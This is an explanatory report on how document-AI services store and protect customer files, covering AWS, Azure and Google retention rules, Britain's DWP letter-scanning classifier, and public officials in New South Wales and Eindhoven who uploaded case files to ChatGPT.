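Suppose a bank scans an application form, payslips, tax forms and bank statements into one 40-page PDF and puts it in its own cloud storage. The bank submits the PDF to each service as a batch job with the default settings. Each job finishes at 10 a.m. on 1 March, and the bank saves the results.

| Service | Copy | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| All three | The bank's PDF | When the bank deletes it |
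| All three | The results the bank saved | When the bank deletes them |
| Textract Core | Encrypted content in the region of use | No date in the FAQ; the bank can ask AWS Support to delete its files |
| Textract Core and Insights | Content kept for service improvement, possibly in another region | No date in the FAQ; when the bank opts out, or asks AWS Support to delete its files |
| Textract Insights | Content kept for abuse detection, possibly in another American region | By 31 March |
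| Azure | Encrypted PDF in shared regional storage | No exact time; within 24 hours under the 2025 wording |
| Azure | Results in the same storage | 10 a.m. on 2 March, or when the bank deletes them |
| Google | Encrypted PDF for the batch job | Usually soon after 10 a.m. on 1 March; within a day at most |
| Google | Log of the request's time and size | No exact time |

Custom extraction in Textract Insights handles at most 20 pages per document unless the customer turns on splitting, so the bank would have to let the software divide the packet. In November 2026, AWS offered Insights only in northern Virginia and Oregon, so a European bank would have to send the packet to the United States. Insights can mask personal details in its output, but AWS receives the unmasked pages first.

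The bank's own copies may outlast all the others, because none of the providers' deletion periods applies to them. AWS's *Data Protection in Amazon Textract* states that AWS protects its infrastructure and the customer is responsible for the security settings of its own content. Securing the Amazon storage area that OpticsML left open was therefore the customer's responsibility, and careful terms for document reading would not have closed it.

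If an employee names a batch job after the applicant, another copy of the name may end up in AWS's diagnostic logs. AWS strongly advises customers not to put such details in free-text fields. The AWS and Google Cloud contracts also exclude resource names and tags from the definition of customer data, so a surname in the name of a batch job has less contractual protection than the same surname on the payslip.

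### Why generative services keep more

Conventional OCR does little except copy the text on a page, so its provider has little reason to look for misuse. A general language model can also write malicious software or help someone plan a crime, so providers run abuse monitoring, in which software checks what customers send and what the model produces. Some checks happen immediately, but a pattern of misuse may appear only across many requests, and providers need stored copies to find it afterwards.

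For Textract Insights, AWS may keep content for up to 30 days for this purpose. AWS describes this storage separately from service improvement, so a bank should not assume that the opt-out ends it.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes retention rules that vary by model on Bedrock, the company's service for renting language models. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic that an automatic classifier flags, for up to 30 days. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read flagged items. Eligible customers of a special programme can avoid this storage, but only until 31 December 2026. An insurer that switches to a newer model for better accuracy may therefore also change how long AWS keeps its claims files. The Textract FAQ does not name the model behind Insights, so a customer cannot tell from these rules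 whether AWS keeps every page or only flagged ones.

Flagging particularly concerns public bodies. A child protection report or a domestic violence file describes the kind of harm that classifiers look for, and a false alarm could expose the file to a reviewer at the provider. Bedrock also scans images for child sexual abuse material, and AWS may store and review flagged images and report them to the authorities. An agency that handles evidence of such crimes needs to settle this with the provider before sending any files.

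Two AWS products can appear on the same bill but send a mortgage file to different companies. When a customer uses a model through Bedrock, AWS does not share the inputs it retains with the company that made the model. AWS also sells Claude Platform on AWS. Under the AWS terms for that product, Anthropic processes the content outside AWS, in a location that Anthropic chooses.

A bank may also read its documents with Microsoft's Azure Document Intelligence and pass the text to a language model in Azure OpenAI. In Lesson's *How can I get a zero data retention agreement* (2026), a forum question, a company that processed property appraisals asked how to stop Microsoft from keeping its prompts and outputs. One moderator replied that Microsoft keeps them for up to 30 days by default, does not train models on them and offers no public plan for zero retention. Another replied that customers can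 apply for an exemption called modified abuse monitoring. Microsoft's documentation supports the second answer, since it allows "managed customers", those with a Microsoft account team, to apply.

According to a reply to Moreno's *I want to enable Zero Data Retention* (2025), the exemption requires an enterprise-type agreement and Microsoft's approval, and pay-as-you-go customers do not qualify. Moreno had posted the question under Document Intelligence, but the answer described only Azure OpenAI. Approval would stop the language model's abuse logs but would not change the document service's 24-hour storage. Other Azure OpenAI features, such as saved conversations and uploaded files, also store content separately from the abuse logs.

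In Simon's *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a customer noticed in February 2025 that Microsoft's privacy page no longer included a sentence about 30-day storage, and asked whether the policy still applied. The moderators' replies to Moreno and Lesson show that it did.

Google's service terms set a stricter default for generative services. Without permission, Google Cloud does not store prompts outside the customer's account for longer than it reasonably needs to create the output, and does not store the output there at all. However, Google's cloud contract allows Google to log prompts for review when automated tools detect possible abuse. This is closer to the flag-based storage for OpenAI models on Bedrock than to the blanket storage for the two Claude models.

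### When the provider's staff can look

Support engineers, like reviewers of flagged content, may see a page. AWS prohibits its staff from accessing customer data remotely and designs its systems to prevent such access. It allows exceptions when the customer asks for help, when access is necessary to prevent fraud and abuse, or when the law requires it.

Google Cloud gives its support staff no access to customers' documents by default. If they need to see one, the customer receives a notification and can allow or refuse access through Access Approval. This works only if the person who receives the notification understands what the file contains. A separate service, Access Transparency, shows the customer what support staff did while they had access.

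Customers can also bypass these controls. An employee who attaches a misread payslip to a support request creates a new copy, which the automatic deletion of batch files was not designed to cover. Google requires customers to redact personal data from such examples before sending them. The details they must remove include tax allowances, marital status and the names of dependants, which can appear on ordinary payroll and tax forms.

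### What a certificate covers

All three companies point to outside audits. Google Cloud lists SOC 2 and ISO 27018 among its regular audits and describes Document AI as compliant with FedRAMP High. AWS lists SOC, ISO and payment card standards for Textract. These names often settle a procurement question quickly, but each of them covers something limited:

- **SOC 2** is a report in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. Security is always in scope, while the company decides whether to include confidentiality, privacy and two other subjects. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period.
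- **ISO 27018** is an international code of practice for public cloud companies that process personal data on behalf of customers.
- **FedRAMP** is the American government's programme for assessing cloud services before federal agencies use them. Its High level is for data whose loss could cause severe or catastrophic harm.

An auditor may find that a provider encrypts files and restricts staff access, but the audit does not cover whether the bank should have sent those files or what permissions the bank set on its own storage.

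A certificate also does not show whether the provider trains on the pages. Under ISO 27018, a cloud company should process personal data only for purposes that its customer has instructed. Amazon's terms count service improvement as one of those instructions, so Amazon can use the pages for that purpose by default and still hold the certificate.

Compliance can also depend on the customer's settings. Dendron's *Security*, a page adapted from AWS's developer guide for Textract, tells customers to opt out before they process data covered by the payment card standard. The page may be out of date, because it directs them to AWS Support rather than the current opt-out policy. In the United States, a customer may also use Textract for protected health information only after signing a special agreement with AWS. A procurement officer who sees both standards on Amazon's list still has to check whether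 the organisation's account meets these conditions.

### Promises and technical limits

Google promises by contract not to train on customer data. If Google breaks that promise, the bank has a claim against it, but the contract does not make training impossible, and the bank may never find out. Amazon's opt-out has the same weakness, because the bank changes a setting and then relies on Amazon to apply it.

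A technical measure limits what can happen to the data regardless of anyone's intentions, but its strength depends on who controls it. Google Cloud says that Vision API, its image-reading service, generates a temporary key for each batch request and encrypts the data with it before writing to disk. Google concludes that no human has access to the file. Someone who later found a leftover file would need a key that no longer existed. While the job runs, however, Google's software must decrypt the page to read it, so the bank still relies on Google to run that software as described. Only specialised hardware, or a model on the bank's own machines, can remove much of that reliance.

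Customers can verify a few points themselves. An Azure OpenAI customer with an exemption can check its account for a property named ContentLogging, which appears with the value "false" only when logging is off. A bank that uses Document Intelligence can delete a result and then request it again. If the service returns nothing, the bank's key no longer retrieves the result, but the bank cannot inspect Microsoft's storage to confirm that every copy is gone.

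## A British benefits department's letter-scanning system

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions in Britain, rents computers in Amazon's cloud but runs its own document AI on them. Its two Whitemail tools process about 25,000 scanned letters a day. The Vulnerability Scanner looks for people who may need urgent help, and Whitemail Insights sorts post by subject. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, an entry in the British government's public register of algorithmic tools, is the fullest account of both.

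White mail is post that does not arrive on one of DWP's own forms. *DWP AI* (Dent, 2025) attributes the name to the envelopes, since individuals tend to use white ones and companies and other departments tend to use brown ones. White mail makes up 8 million of the 24 million documents DWP handles each year, according to slides by Anderton, a manager in the unit that built the tools. These letters contain whatever the writer thought DWP should know, rather than answers to a form's specific questions.

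### From envelope to daily list

Most of the developers came from Accenture, a consulting company, and worked under DWP project managers in a joint unit called the Garage. After DWP's mail unit has scanned a letter, the system handles it in four steps:

1. It runs OCR on the typed or handwritten text.
2. It redacts personal details.
3. The Vulnerability Scanner compares the redacted text with eight themes, which include suicide and self-harm, domestic violence, and drug and alcohol misuse. If a theme fits, the letter's reference number and the theme go on a daily list.
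4. If no theme fits, Whitemail Insights gives the letter one of nine subject labels, such as "change of address".

An analytics team checks the daily list and passes cases to the staff who handle the benefit or support vulnerable people. These staff can open the original scan and decide whether to act. DWP states that neither tool affects anyone's entitlement or payments. Ordinary casework continues, so a letter the scanner misses should still reach a caseworker, but later.

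The platform has no connection to or from the internet, and its parts communicate over private, encrypted links. This protects against the mistake that exposed Ascension's mortgage archive, because a missing password would not expose the letters online. It does not protect against misuse by people with access. DWP says it vets the maintenance teams, which include the Garage.

In the record, DWP lists Accenture as its only third party, although Amazon supplies the computers. DWP also does not name the software that recognises the handwriting. If it is Amazon's Textract, Amazon could use the letters to improve its services unless DWP has opted out.

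Human review depends on what the reviewers know about the tool. In January 2024 a minister told a member of the House of Lords that DWP did not train its staff to use or assess AI decisions, because AI did not replace their judgement (Younger, 2024). In the 2025 record, DWP describes the people who receive the list as trained staff but enters "N/A" under required training. These staff may be well trained in helping someone who is suicidal but not know which kinds of letter the scanner tends to miss.

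### One letter through the classifier

Both tools use BART-large-MNLI, a language model from Facebook AI with about 406 million parameters. In this system, the model only scores how well a label fits a text. It does not generate text, although Anderton's slides describe the technology as generative AI.

The model learned to do this from MNLI, a public collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, it had to predict whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "My brother travelled" follows from "My brother drove to Leeds", while "My brother never left home" contradicts it. A developer can use the same skill to sort letters into themes without showing the model any sorted letters, which is why the method is called zero-shot classification.

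Suppose that DWP receives this invented letter:

> My name is Carol Hughes, National Insurance number QQ 12 34 56 C. You stopped my money in March because I missed the assessment. I was on a psychiatric ward. I owe my landlord, Mr Patel, two months' rent, and most nights I think about ending it all.

The system removes the two names and the National Insurance number. It then turns each theme into a sentence, such as "This letter is about suicide or self-harm". For each sentence, the model estimates the probability that it follows from the letter. The model might give 0.93 for suicide and self-harm, 0.88 for financial hardship and 0.04 for domestic violence. With a threshold of 0.80, the letter goes on the daily list under the first two themes.

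DWP also considered searching for fixed patterns of words. A search for "suicide" would miss Carol's letter because she never uses the word, whereas the model can connect "ending it all" with suicide. But the model might have given her letter a low score if she had written only that she had given her dog to a neighbour and would not trouble the office after Friday, because she would not have stated the danger.

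The result also depends on how the developers phrase the label. "Suicide", "self-harm" and "wanting to die" can produce different scores for the same letter, so DWP tested synonyms as well as thresholds. With a lower threshold, the system finds more people in danger but also sends staff more letters that need no urgent action.

### Fifteen test letters per theme

During development, DWP tested the classifier on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some publicly available examples and two redacted real letters. If it used exactly 15 for each of the two tools' 17 themes, the synthetic set contained 255 documents, about 1 per cent of one day's post.

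DWP reports that the model had no failures, but 15 letters are too few to measure how often it misses someone. A scanner that misses one in ten letters from suicidal people would still get all 15 right about a fifth of the time. If one in a hundred of the day's letters came from someone in danger, that scanner would miss 25 people a day. The developers also used the test documents to choose the label wording and thresholds, so good results on them were to be expected.

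Synthetic letters may also be easier for the scanner to interpret than real ones. DWP based the Vulnerability Scanner's synthetic letters on dummy letters from its own customer support specialists, who know what each theme should cover. A person in distress may write three pages about a missing payment and mention an overdose in half a sentence. DWP says its software converts handwriting with "high precision" but gives no figure, and the software may misread the word that shows the writer is at risk.

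After the launch, staff checked the outputs daily and adjusted the thresholds. These checks are a better test than the synthetic letters because they use real post. However, checking the letters the scanner flagged reveals false alarms but not missed cases. To find those, staff would also have to read a sample of the letters it passed over, and DWP does not say whether they did. DWP names the standard measures it used, including recall (the share of relevant letters that a system finds), but publishes no results.

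In February 2025, an MP asked how DWP had assessed the tool's effectiveness. The minister replied that staff had widely adopted it "due to its positive impact on customer experience", but gave no numbers (Western, 2025, *Department for Work and Pensions*).

### Whether the models receive personal data

DWP states that the data entering and leaving its models contain no "PII", protected characteristics or proxies for them. PII (personally identifiable information) often means details such as a name or an account number. The legal term "personal data" also covers information that identifies a person only indirectly, so the data might include personal data even if they contain no names.

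At best, the statement describes the classifier, not the whole system. The handwriting software has to process Carol's entire letter, including her name, her hospital stay and Mr Patel's name, because the system cannot redact a word before recognising it. The redaction step then has to process the same text to find what to remove. Redaction also misses some details. For example, a rule that looks for two letters, six digits and a final letter will overlook a National Insurance number if the handwriting software has misread a 5 as an S.

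Even perfect redaction would leave the classifier with mentions of the psychiatric ward, the debt and the thoughts of suicide, because these are what the scanner looks for. DWP's claim about protected characteristics fails for the same reason. Mental health is one of the scanner's themes, and British equality law protects people with disabilities, which can include long-term mental illness. If the system removed every sign of a protected characteristic, it could not screen letters for mental health.

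The facts also remain linked to Carol. DWP writes that each document has a unique ID that staff can use to trace the customer's record. The redacted text has to stay connected to that ID during the analysis, or the system could not put the right ID on the list. Data are anonymous only if nobody can reasonably connect them to a person again, and DWP can use its own records to trace the ID to Carol's name. The data are therefore pseudonymised, and in DWP's hands they are still personal data. They are also special category data because they concern her health.

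| What DWP holds | Example | Legal status for DWP |
|---|---|---|
| Scan and full transcript | Carol's whole letter | Personal data, partly special category |
| Redacted text with its reference number | A psychiatric patient owes rent and thinks of suicide | Pseudonymised, so still personal |
| Entry on the daily list | "Document 12345: suicide and self-harm" | Pseudonymised, so still personal |
| Trend report | 310 letters about a change of address this week | Anonymous, unless a small count points to someone |

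Only the trend figures in the daily report can be described as "anonymised", although DWP uses the word for the whole report. There is little doubt that the list is personal data for DWP, because the analytics team works inside the department that holds the records. A stranger who obtained the list without access to those records would find it much harder to identify Carol. Whether the list would be personal data for the stranger is a separate question, on which the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025.

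Removing the names is still worthwhile, because someone who stole only the list would get numbers and themes instead of the names of people at risk of suicide. But calling the list anonymous may lead staff to treat it as exempt from privacy law. If Carol asks for a copy of her data, they might not search the daily lists, and she would never learn that DWP had once flagged her, perhaps wrongly, for drug misuse. They might also keep the lists indefinitely. DWP says it deletes the data used for classification but gives no deletion date for the lists.

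DWP's AI security policy requires staff to follow the impact assessment process when they use an AI tool on personal data or add one to work involving such data. DWP carried out an assessment for Whitemail.

### The dispute over telling the writers

DWP introduced the scanner in 2023, according to the reply to Dent's freedom of information request. The public learned more on 27 January 2025, when the Guardian published *White Mail The DWP's automated letter reader* (Booth, 2025) and other newspapers took up the story. In *AI use for welfare system in doubt as scale of DWP setbacks*, Toth (2025) quoted an internal impact assessment in which DWP wrote that people whose letters the tool scans "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative".

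Meagan Levin of Turn2us, a charity for people in financial difficulty, objected that the letters contained medical and financial details and that processing them "without claimants' knowledge and consent is deeply troubling". The government spokesperson quoted in the same article defended trying out prototypes and dropping some of them, but did not address her objection.

Levin's point about consent is the weaker part of her objection. Consent must be freely given, and people who depend on benefits can hardly refuse the department that pays them. DWP instead relies on its functions as a government department and, for health data, the needs of social security as its legal grounds. Under either ground, it must still tell people what happens to their data.

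In an undated written parliamentary answer republished by the website Parallel Parliament, a minister said that DWP's general privacy notice already made customers aware of automated decision-making and that DWP had no plans to publish further details of the systems.

Since February 2024, the government had required all departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about people. Two days after the newspaper reports, someone asked DWP for a list of the AI tools it planned to put on the register. DWP refused, saying it intended to publish the information later. By then it had published one record, for a tool that matches medical conditions in benefit claims.

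ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2025) sets out both sides' arguments. The ICO is the office of the Information Commissioner, who enforces British privacy and freedom of information law. DWP argued that each record had to pass internal checks and that early disclosure might mislead people. The requester replied that a list of names was not a set of records and could do little harm. On 24 September 2025 the Commissioner sided with the requester, giving particular weight to the fact that the request was only for a list. He added that some of the tools were already in use and that DWP had no date for publishing the remaining records. DWP had 30 days to hand over the list.

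DWP published the Whitemail record on 27 November, ten months after the newspaper reports. The Commissioner's decision may not have caused the publication, because it had ordered the release of only a list and does not mention Whitemail. The decision also did not settle whether DWP had told letter writers enough, which is a question of privacy law.

Computer Weekly's *DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny* reports that the campaign group Big Brother Watch complained in July 2025 that DWP withheld or heavily redacted its impact assessments, and that Amnesty International criticised DWP's lack of openness more generally. Both groups were concerned with tools that judge claims and look for fraud. DWP argues that openness about these tools would help criminals, but that argument is weak for Whitemail. Someone who learned how the scanner worked might exaggerate their distress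 to get a quicker reply, but by DWP's account this would not change their payments.

### What DWP has to tell people

Under Article 13 of the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the European law, an organisation that collects data from someone must explain why it uses the data and on what legal basis, who receives them, how long it keeps them and what rights the person has. It must do this when it collects the data and again before it uses them for a new purpose, and may leave out only what the person already knows. Article 14 sets similar duties towards people, such as Carol's landlord, whose data come from someone else, but makes an exception where contacting them would take disproportionate effort. The information must be clear and easy to find.

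The law does not require DWP to name its software. The special duty to explain automated decisions does not apply either if, as DWP says, a member of staff makes every decision. DWP can also argue that the general notice is enough because it has always read its post to run the benefits system and the scanner serves the same purpose.

That notice is DWP's *Personal information charter*, a long web page that DWP says meets people's right to be informed. On it, DWP says it uses AI "to help deliver efficient and effective services" and to detect fraud and error. In a separate list, it says it uses profiling so that people "are offered additional support to access DWP services if they need it". Carol could read both passages and not guess that software would check her letter for signs of suicide. She may never see the page, since someone who writes to DWP on paper may well have no internet access.

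The First-tier Tribunal has also criticised the charter, calling the December 2021 version "inadequate in certain ways". It thought the charter should have separated the different uses of data more clearly. The criticism came in *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), in which a campaigner sought fuller copies of the impact assessments for DWP's fraud tools and lost because the details could help criminals. DWP has expanded the charter's passage on AI since the 2021 version, but still describes its tools only in general terms.

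The tribunal also criticised the assessments themselves because they did not distinguish risks to people's data from risks to DWP's systems. A similar failure to separate the two may explain why DWP reports that it identified "no key risk" at any stage of the Whitemail project. A security review can find no weakness in a system even when the system surprises the people whose letters it processes.

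DWP therefore has a fair case that it may scan the letters, but a much weaker case that it has told the people who wrote them. The sentence in its impact assessment misstates the law, because the duty to inform people does not depend on whether DWP thinks they need to know. The transparency record is far more specific than the charter, but it does not adequately inform claimants either. They would have to know that it existed, and would then read that the models receive no personal data.

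### What faster reading is worth

The case for the scanner rests on DWP's failures to protect vulnerable claimants. The Work and Pensions Committee's *Safeguarding vulnerable claimants* describes an inquiry the MPs opened in July 2023 into DWP's treatment of people at risk. They opened it mainly because they were concerned that poor safeguarding had contributed to claimants' deaths, including by suicide and starvation, according to a Commons statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). Big Issue's *'Dangerous' DWP needs 'deep-rooted change' to stop benefit claimants from dying* reports that Errol Graham starved after DWP stopped his payments, and that Phillipa Day killed herself after DWP made 28 errors in her case.

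Many claimants have no regular contact with staff. In the Work and Pensions Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024), an MP described a person with serious mental illness who applies for disability benefit on a form and never speaks to anyone at DWP. When asked how DWP would find out that this person needed help, an official answered that "they would have to disclose that". Some people disclose their need for help only in a letter.

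In a March 2024 letter, a DWP minister reported that finding the vulnerable people in a day's white mail now took a day instead of weeks (DWP, 2024). Finding them sooner could save the life of someone who writes that they have no food or are thinking of suicide. DWP has not published how many people the scanner flags, how many of them needed help or how soon anyone contacted them, so it is not possible to say how often the faster process has saved a life.

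Flagging a letter is also only the first step, and faster reading alone would not have corrected the 28 errors in Phillipa Day's case. DWP has since set up a safeguarding team (Dunton, 2025, *DWP creates new safeguarding team following MPs concerns*), but the committee's chair considered the change in the department's culture "incremental and too slow" (Markson, 2026, *Culture change at DWP too slow, committee chair warns*). If staff come to treat unflagged letters as safe, people the scanner misses could wait longer than before.

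The scanner adds less intrusion than Levin's objection suggests, because DWP's staff would read the letters anyway. But it does create a new daily list of people, sorted by the most serious problem in their lives. The charter allows DWP to use information for any of its listed purposes, including fraud investigations, and DWP has published no specific rule that keeps the scanner's flags out of them. The list also gives intruders another target. DWP confirmed a cyberattack on its systems in November 2026. Pylas (2026), in *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*, reports no evidence that anyone's details were compromised, and nothing connects the attack to Whitemail.

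The possible benefit justifies scanning the letters, provided that DWP measures what the scanner misses and restricts the use of the list. It does not justify keeping the scanning secret, because the scanner works just as fast when people know about it. Openness could have one real drawback, because a parent who drinks, or a woman whose partner opens her post, might write less frankly. But they also have the most reason to want to know who will see their letters. DWP could explain, in two sentences on the letters it already sends, that software checks incoming post for signs that someone needs urgent help and that a member of staff decides what happens next.

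## Officials who uploaded case files to public chatbots

Workers in the Australian state of New South Wales and the Dutch city of Eindhoven uploaded case files to public chatbots such as ChatGPT without approval. DWP, by contrast, chose and tested its letter scanner and put it on a public register. Chatbots can do many of the same tasks as a document system, because a user can upload a file and ask for a summary, a table or a draft reply. But when workers use one without approval, nobody at the employer has compared providers, read the terms or agreed how long the provider may keep the file.

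### A spreadsheet of flood victims

After severe floods in northern New South Wales in 2022, the state set up the Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program. According to iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*, the program offers to buy flood-prone homes, help pay for rebuilding, or make houses more resilient, for example by raising them. Applicants send their details to the NSW Reconstruction Authority, a state agency.

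Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker at the NSW Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet about Resilient Homes Program applicants to ChatGPT. The spreadsheet had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows, according to the authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*. It contained names, addresses, dates of birth, case notes, health information and some comments on people's finances, but no bank details, passport numbers or tax file numbers.

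*New details emerge on RA data breach* (Butcher, 2026) reports further details from a parliamentary hearing in February 2026. Kristie Clarke, an executive director of the authority, said that the worker had downloaded the file from a Salesforce database, against government IT policy, and put it into a personal ChatGPT account. The authority's IT monitoring detected the file, but when the authority asked for a copy, the worker handed over the wrong files and provided the right ones only after several more requests. Forensic analysts then worked out whose details the file contained.

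The authority formally told Janelle Saffin, the responsible minister, on 7 July. The public learned of the upload on 6 October, almost seven months after it happened. The authority first estimated that the upload affected up to 3,000 people, and by 14 October it had settled on 2,031, according to Times News Group's *NSW authority’s AI breach exposes 2000+ locals* (2025).

The NSW Reconstruction Authority explained in its first public notice, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, that it had wanted all the information it needed to notify every affected person correctly. That is a good reason for individual letters to take time, but not for leaving applicants without a general warning. The authority published the notice before the count was final, so it evidently didn't need a final count to warn people. Saffin told the hearing that the delay "wasn't satisfactory".

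Janelle Saffin also ordered an independent review, which she announced in *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach* (2025). According to the authority's summary, the reviewers found weaknesses in its governance, training and data security. They called for stronger policies, clearer decision-making and more regular checks of security controls. The summary is too general to show which weakness let a temporary worker export so many records, or which one caused the delay. In response, the authority has limited manual downloads from its core systems, tightened access permissions, blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools, expanded mandatory training and set up a dedicated privacy team.

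### Thirty days of uploads in Eindhoven

The Australian case involved one worker and one spreadsheet, but in Eindhoven the practice was more widespread. According to Lintermans's *Privacy and LLMs*, the city council analysed what its staff had sent to public AI websites between 23 September and 23 October 2025. It found many files containing the personal data of residents and employees, including CVs, internal reports and records under the Youth Act, the law that makes Dutch councils responsible for youth care. Most of the files came from social services. Lintermans co-founded a company that sells AI workshops, so he has an interest in the lesson he draws, but he bases his account of the files on a letter to the city council.

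A youth-care record may describe a child's behaviour, a parent's addiction or a suspicion of abuse. Neither the child nor the parents chose to share it with a chatbot company, and the official who uploaded it probably gave the company little thought. *AI in the Workplace* (Westhoeve, 2026), a law firm's commentary on the case, attributes the uploads to ignorance and convenience, not malice.

The council reported a data breach to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch privacy regulator, on 23 October, the last day of the period it had checked. It blocked ChatGPT and other public AI sites, allowed staff to use only Microsoft's Copilot inside the council's secured environment, and tightened its monitoring. It also asked OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to delete the files.

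The AP had already stepped up its supervision of Eindhoven council in March 2023 because of signs that the council reported breaches late or not at all, skipped mandatory privacy assessments and kept residents' data too long (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP intensifies oversight of Eindhoven municipality* (2023)). The supervision was still going on in October 2024, when the AP answered a progress report from the council (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Reactie voortgangsrapportage geïntensiveerd toezicht* (2024)), but it evidently did not keep staff from causing new breaches.

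### Why the upload itself is a breach

Nobody has shown that a stranger read the Australian spreadsheet or the Eindhoven files. The authority in New South Wales searched the internet and the dark web, found no copies and told applicants that it believed the risk of misuse was low. It is unclear what harm, if any, an unread file on a server does.

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach includes any security failure that leads to unauthorised disclosure, even if nobody reads the data. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) applied this to chatbots in a warning reported by Computable, a Dutch technology news site. The AP defines a breach as access to personal data that is not allowed or not intended. When an employee enters personal data in a chatbot against the employer's rules, the chatbot company gains unauthorised access, so the breach occurs as soon as the data is entered.

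Similarly, a benefits office that sends a medical report to the wrong house has lost control of the report, whether or not anyone there opens the envelope. Letters accounted for 25,189 of the 39,407 data breaches reported in the Netherlands in 2025, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Datalekkenrapportage 2025* (2026). In a June 2026 letter held by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026), the Dutch government also wrote that a data breach breaks the confidentiality of the data for everyone affected.

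The AP's warning describes two incidents that employers had reported. At a family doctor's practice, an employee entered patients' medical data into a chatbot, and at a telecoms company, an employee entered a file that included customers' addresses. The regulator has received more reports of breaches caused by chatbots at work, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches*.

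If an employer allows staff to use a chatbot, the same upload is not a breach, but the AP adds that it is often still unlawful. A council that permits ChatGPT therefore avoids a breach, but its permission does not create a legal basis for sending youth-care records to the chatbot.

The NSW Reconstruction Authority reported no evidence that a third party had accessed the data, but OpenAI is itself a third party and had received the whole file. On 26 March 2026, a year after the upload, the authority published an entry in its public register of breaches that lists the period the data were available as "Ongoing". A dark web search can find a published copy, but it cannot show what remains on OpenAI's servers.

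Files that nobody has read can still cause harm later if the provider is itself breached or uses the contents to train a model. Applicants can do little to prepare for this. The authority advised them to check their bank statements and watch for scams, which is sensible advice against fraud but doesn't address the exposure of health information, which can't be cancelled like a bank card.

### Personal accounts and business accounts

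Whether an upload is authorised depends largely on the type of account. With a personal account, the employee accepts the provider's consumer terms, to which the employer is not a party. With a business account, the employer has a contract with the provider that can make it the employer's data processor and limit what it does with the files.

| | Personal account | Business account |
|---|---|---|
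| Who accepts the terms | The employee | The employer |
| Storage | Most chatbot companies store everything users enter, according to the AP | Depends on the contract; on Azure OpenAI, up to 30 days by default |
| Training | Commonly allowed unless the user switches it off | Commonly excluded by default |
| Who can retrieve the conversation | The employee | Often the employer's administrators as well |

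The training setting matters most for someone who uploads a case file in a hurry. On a personal account, the applicants' privacy may depend on whether the worker has changed that setting, and the employer cannot check this. The authority did not state in its public notices whether the worker in New South Wales had changed it. The AP suggests that organisations could agree with a provider that it will not store what staff enter, but only an organisation with a contract can negotiate this.

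The AP mentions Copilot alongside ChatGPT as an assistant whose use at work carries risks, while Eindhoven chose Copilot as its safe alternative. Microsoft offers Copilot to both consumers and organisations, so an instruction to "use Copilot" protects residents only if staff sign in with their work account.

Even with a business account, the provider may store content to detect abuse, as with the dedicated document services, and the employer still has to decide whether a youth-care record should go there at all. Eindhoven's move to Copilot calls for the kind of privacy assessment that the AP criticised the council for skipping.

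### Why the extent is hard to establish

Lintermans reports that Eindhoven could not determine how much its staff had uploaded before the 30 days it checked, so it could not inform the affected people individually. ChatGPT had been available for almost three years by then. The files from those 30 days may be a small part of the total, but multiplying them by the number of months would not give a reliable estimate, because chatbot use was growing and one large case can produce a burst of uploads.

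Employers have few records from which to reconstruct such uploads. Network logs may show that a computer sent several megabytes to a chatbot's website, but the connection is encrypted, so the logs do not show what was sent unless the employer has installed software that inspects it. Employers also delete logs after a time, partly to avoid keeping a long record of what their staff do online. A count of uploaded files omits text pasted into the chat window, and work done on a phone or home computer may never pass through the employer's network.

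The provider's copy of the file would be better evidence, but a personal account belongs to the employee. The authority in New South Wales therefore had to ask the person who caused the breach which file it was, and the first answer was wrong. The AP describes a similar problem in its 2025 report. After a cyberattack, an IT company had too few logs to establish what the intruder had stolen, so it believed what the intruder said and misinformed its customers about the risk. The regulator advises assuming the worst when the size of an attack is in doubt. By that standard, the authority should have treated every applicant in the spreadsheet as affected until the analysts had ruled them out. An employer can prepare for such disputes by having its database log a digital fingerprint of each exported file, a short code computed from the contents. It can then check within seconds whether the file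 a worker hands over is the one that was exported.

Asking for deletion has similar limits. To comply with Eindhoven's request, OpenAI would have to find the right conversations, possibly in accounts employees had opened in their own names. The council cannot inspect OpenAI's storage afterwards.

National statistics do not show how often officials upload case files to public chatbots. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) sorts breaches into categories such as letters, emails and cyberattacks but has no category for chatbots, and its 2025 report discusses AI mainly as a tool for fraudsters. Chatbot uploads may be among the 4,074 breaches listed as "other". Even a separate category would include only the uploads that employers had noticed and reported.

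### What employers can do about it

Written rules are the cheapest measure, but they did not prevent the uploads in either case. The worker in New South Wales broke an existing IT policy. The Dutch government's guide to responsible use of generative AI (Eerste Kamer, 2025) dates from April 2025, five months before the uploads that Eindhoven found.

Training should help when officials upload files out of ignorance, if the right people attend. In Gemeente Utrecht's *Verslag FG januari* (2025), the data protection officer of another Dutch city reports that participation in its privacy course was rising but lagged in some departments, including ones that handle very sensitive data about vulnerable residents. It was also not always clear how the courses related to people's jobs. A social worker with a 60-page file and a report due that afternoon needs to know which tools are allowed for summarising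 the file, and a general course on privacy principles may not cover that.

A block applies to all staff, including those who skipped the course. The usual objection is that staff will continue the practice where their employer can't detect it. Lintermans argues that people find ways around bans, though he offers no figures. This is plausible, since an official can forward a file to a private address or photograph the screen with a phone, and the employer's monitoring would not detect the upload. This also makes a block hard to evaluate. If Eindhoven repeated its 30-day check and found no uploads, the result could mean that staff had stopped or that they had moved to their phones.

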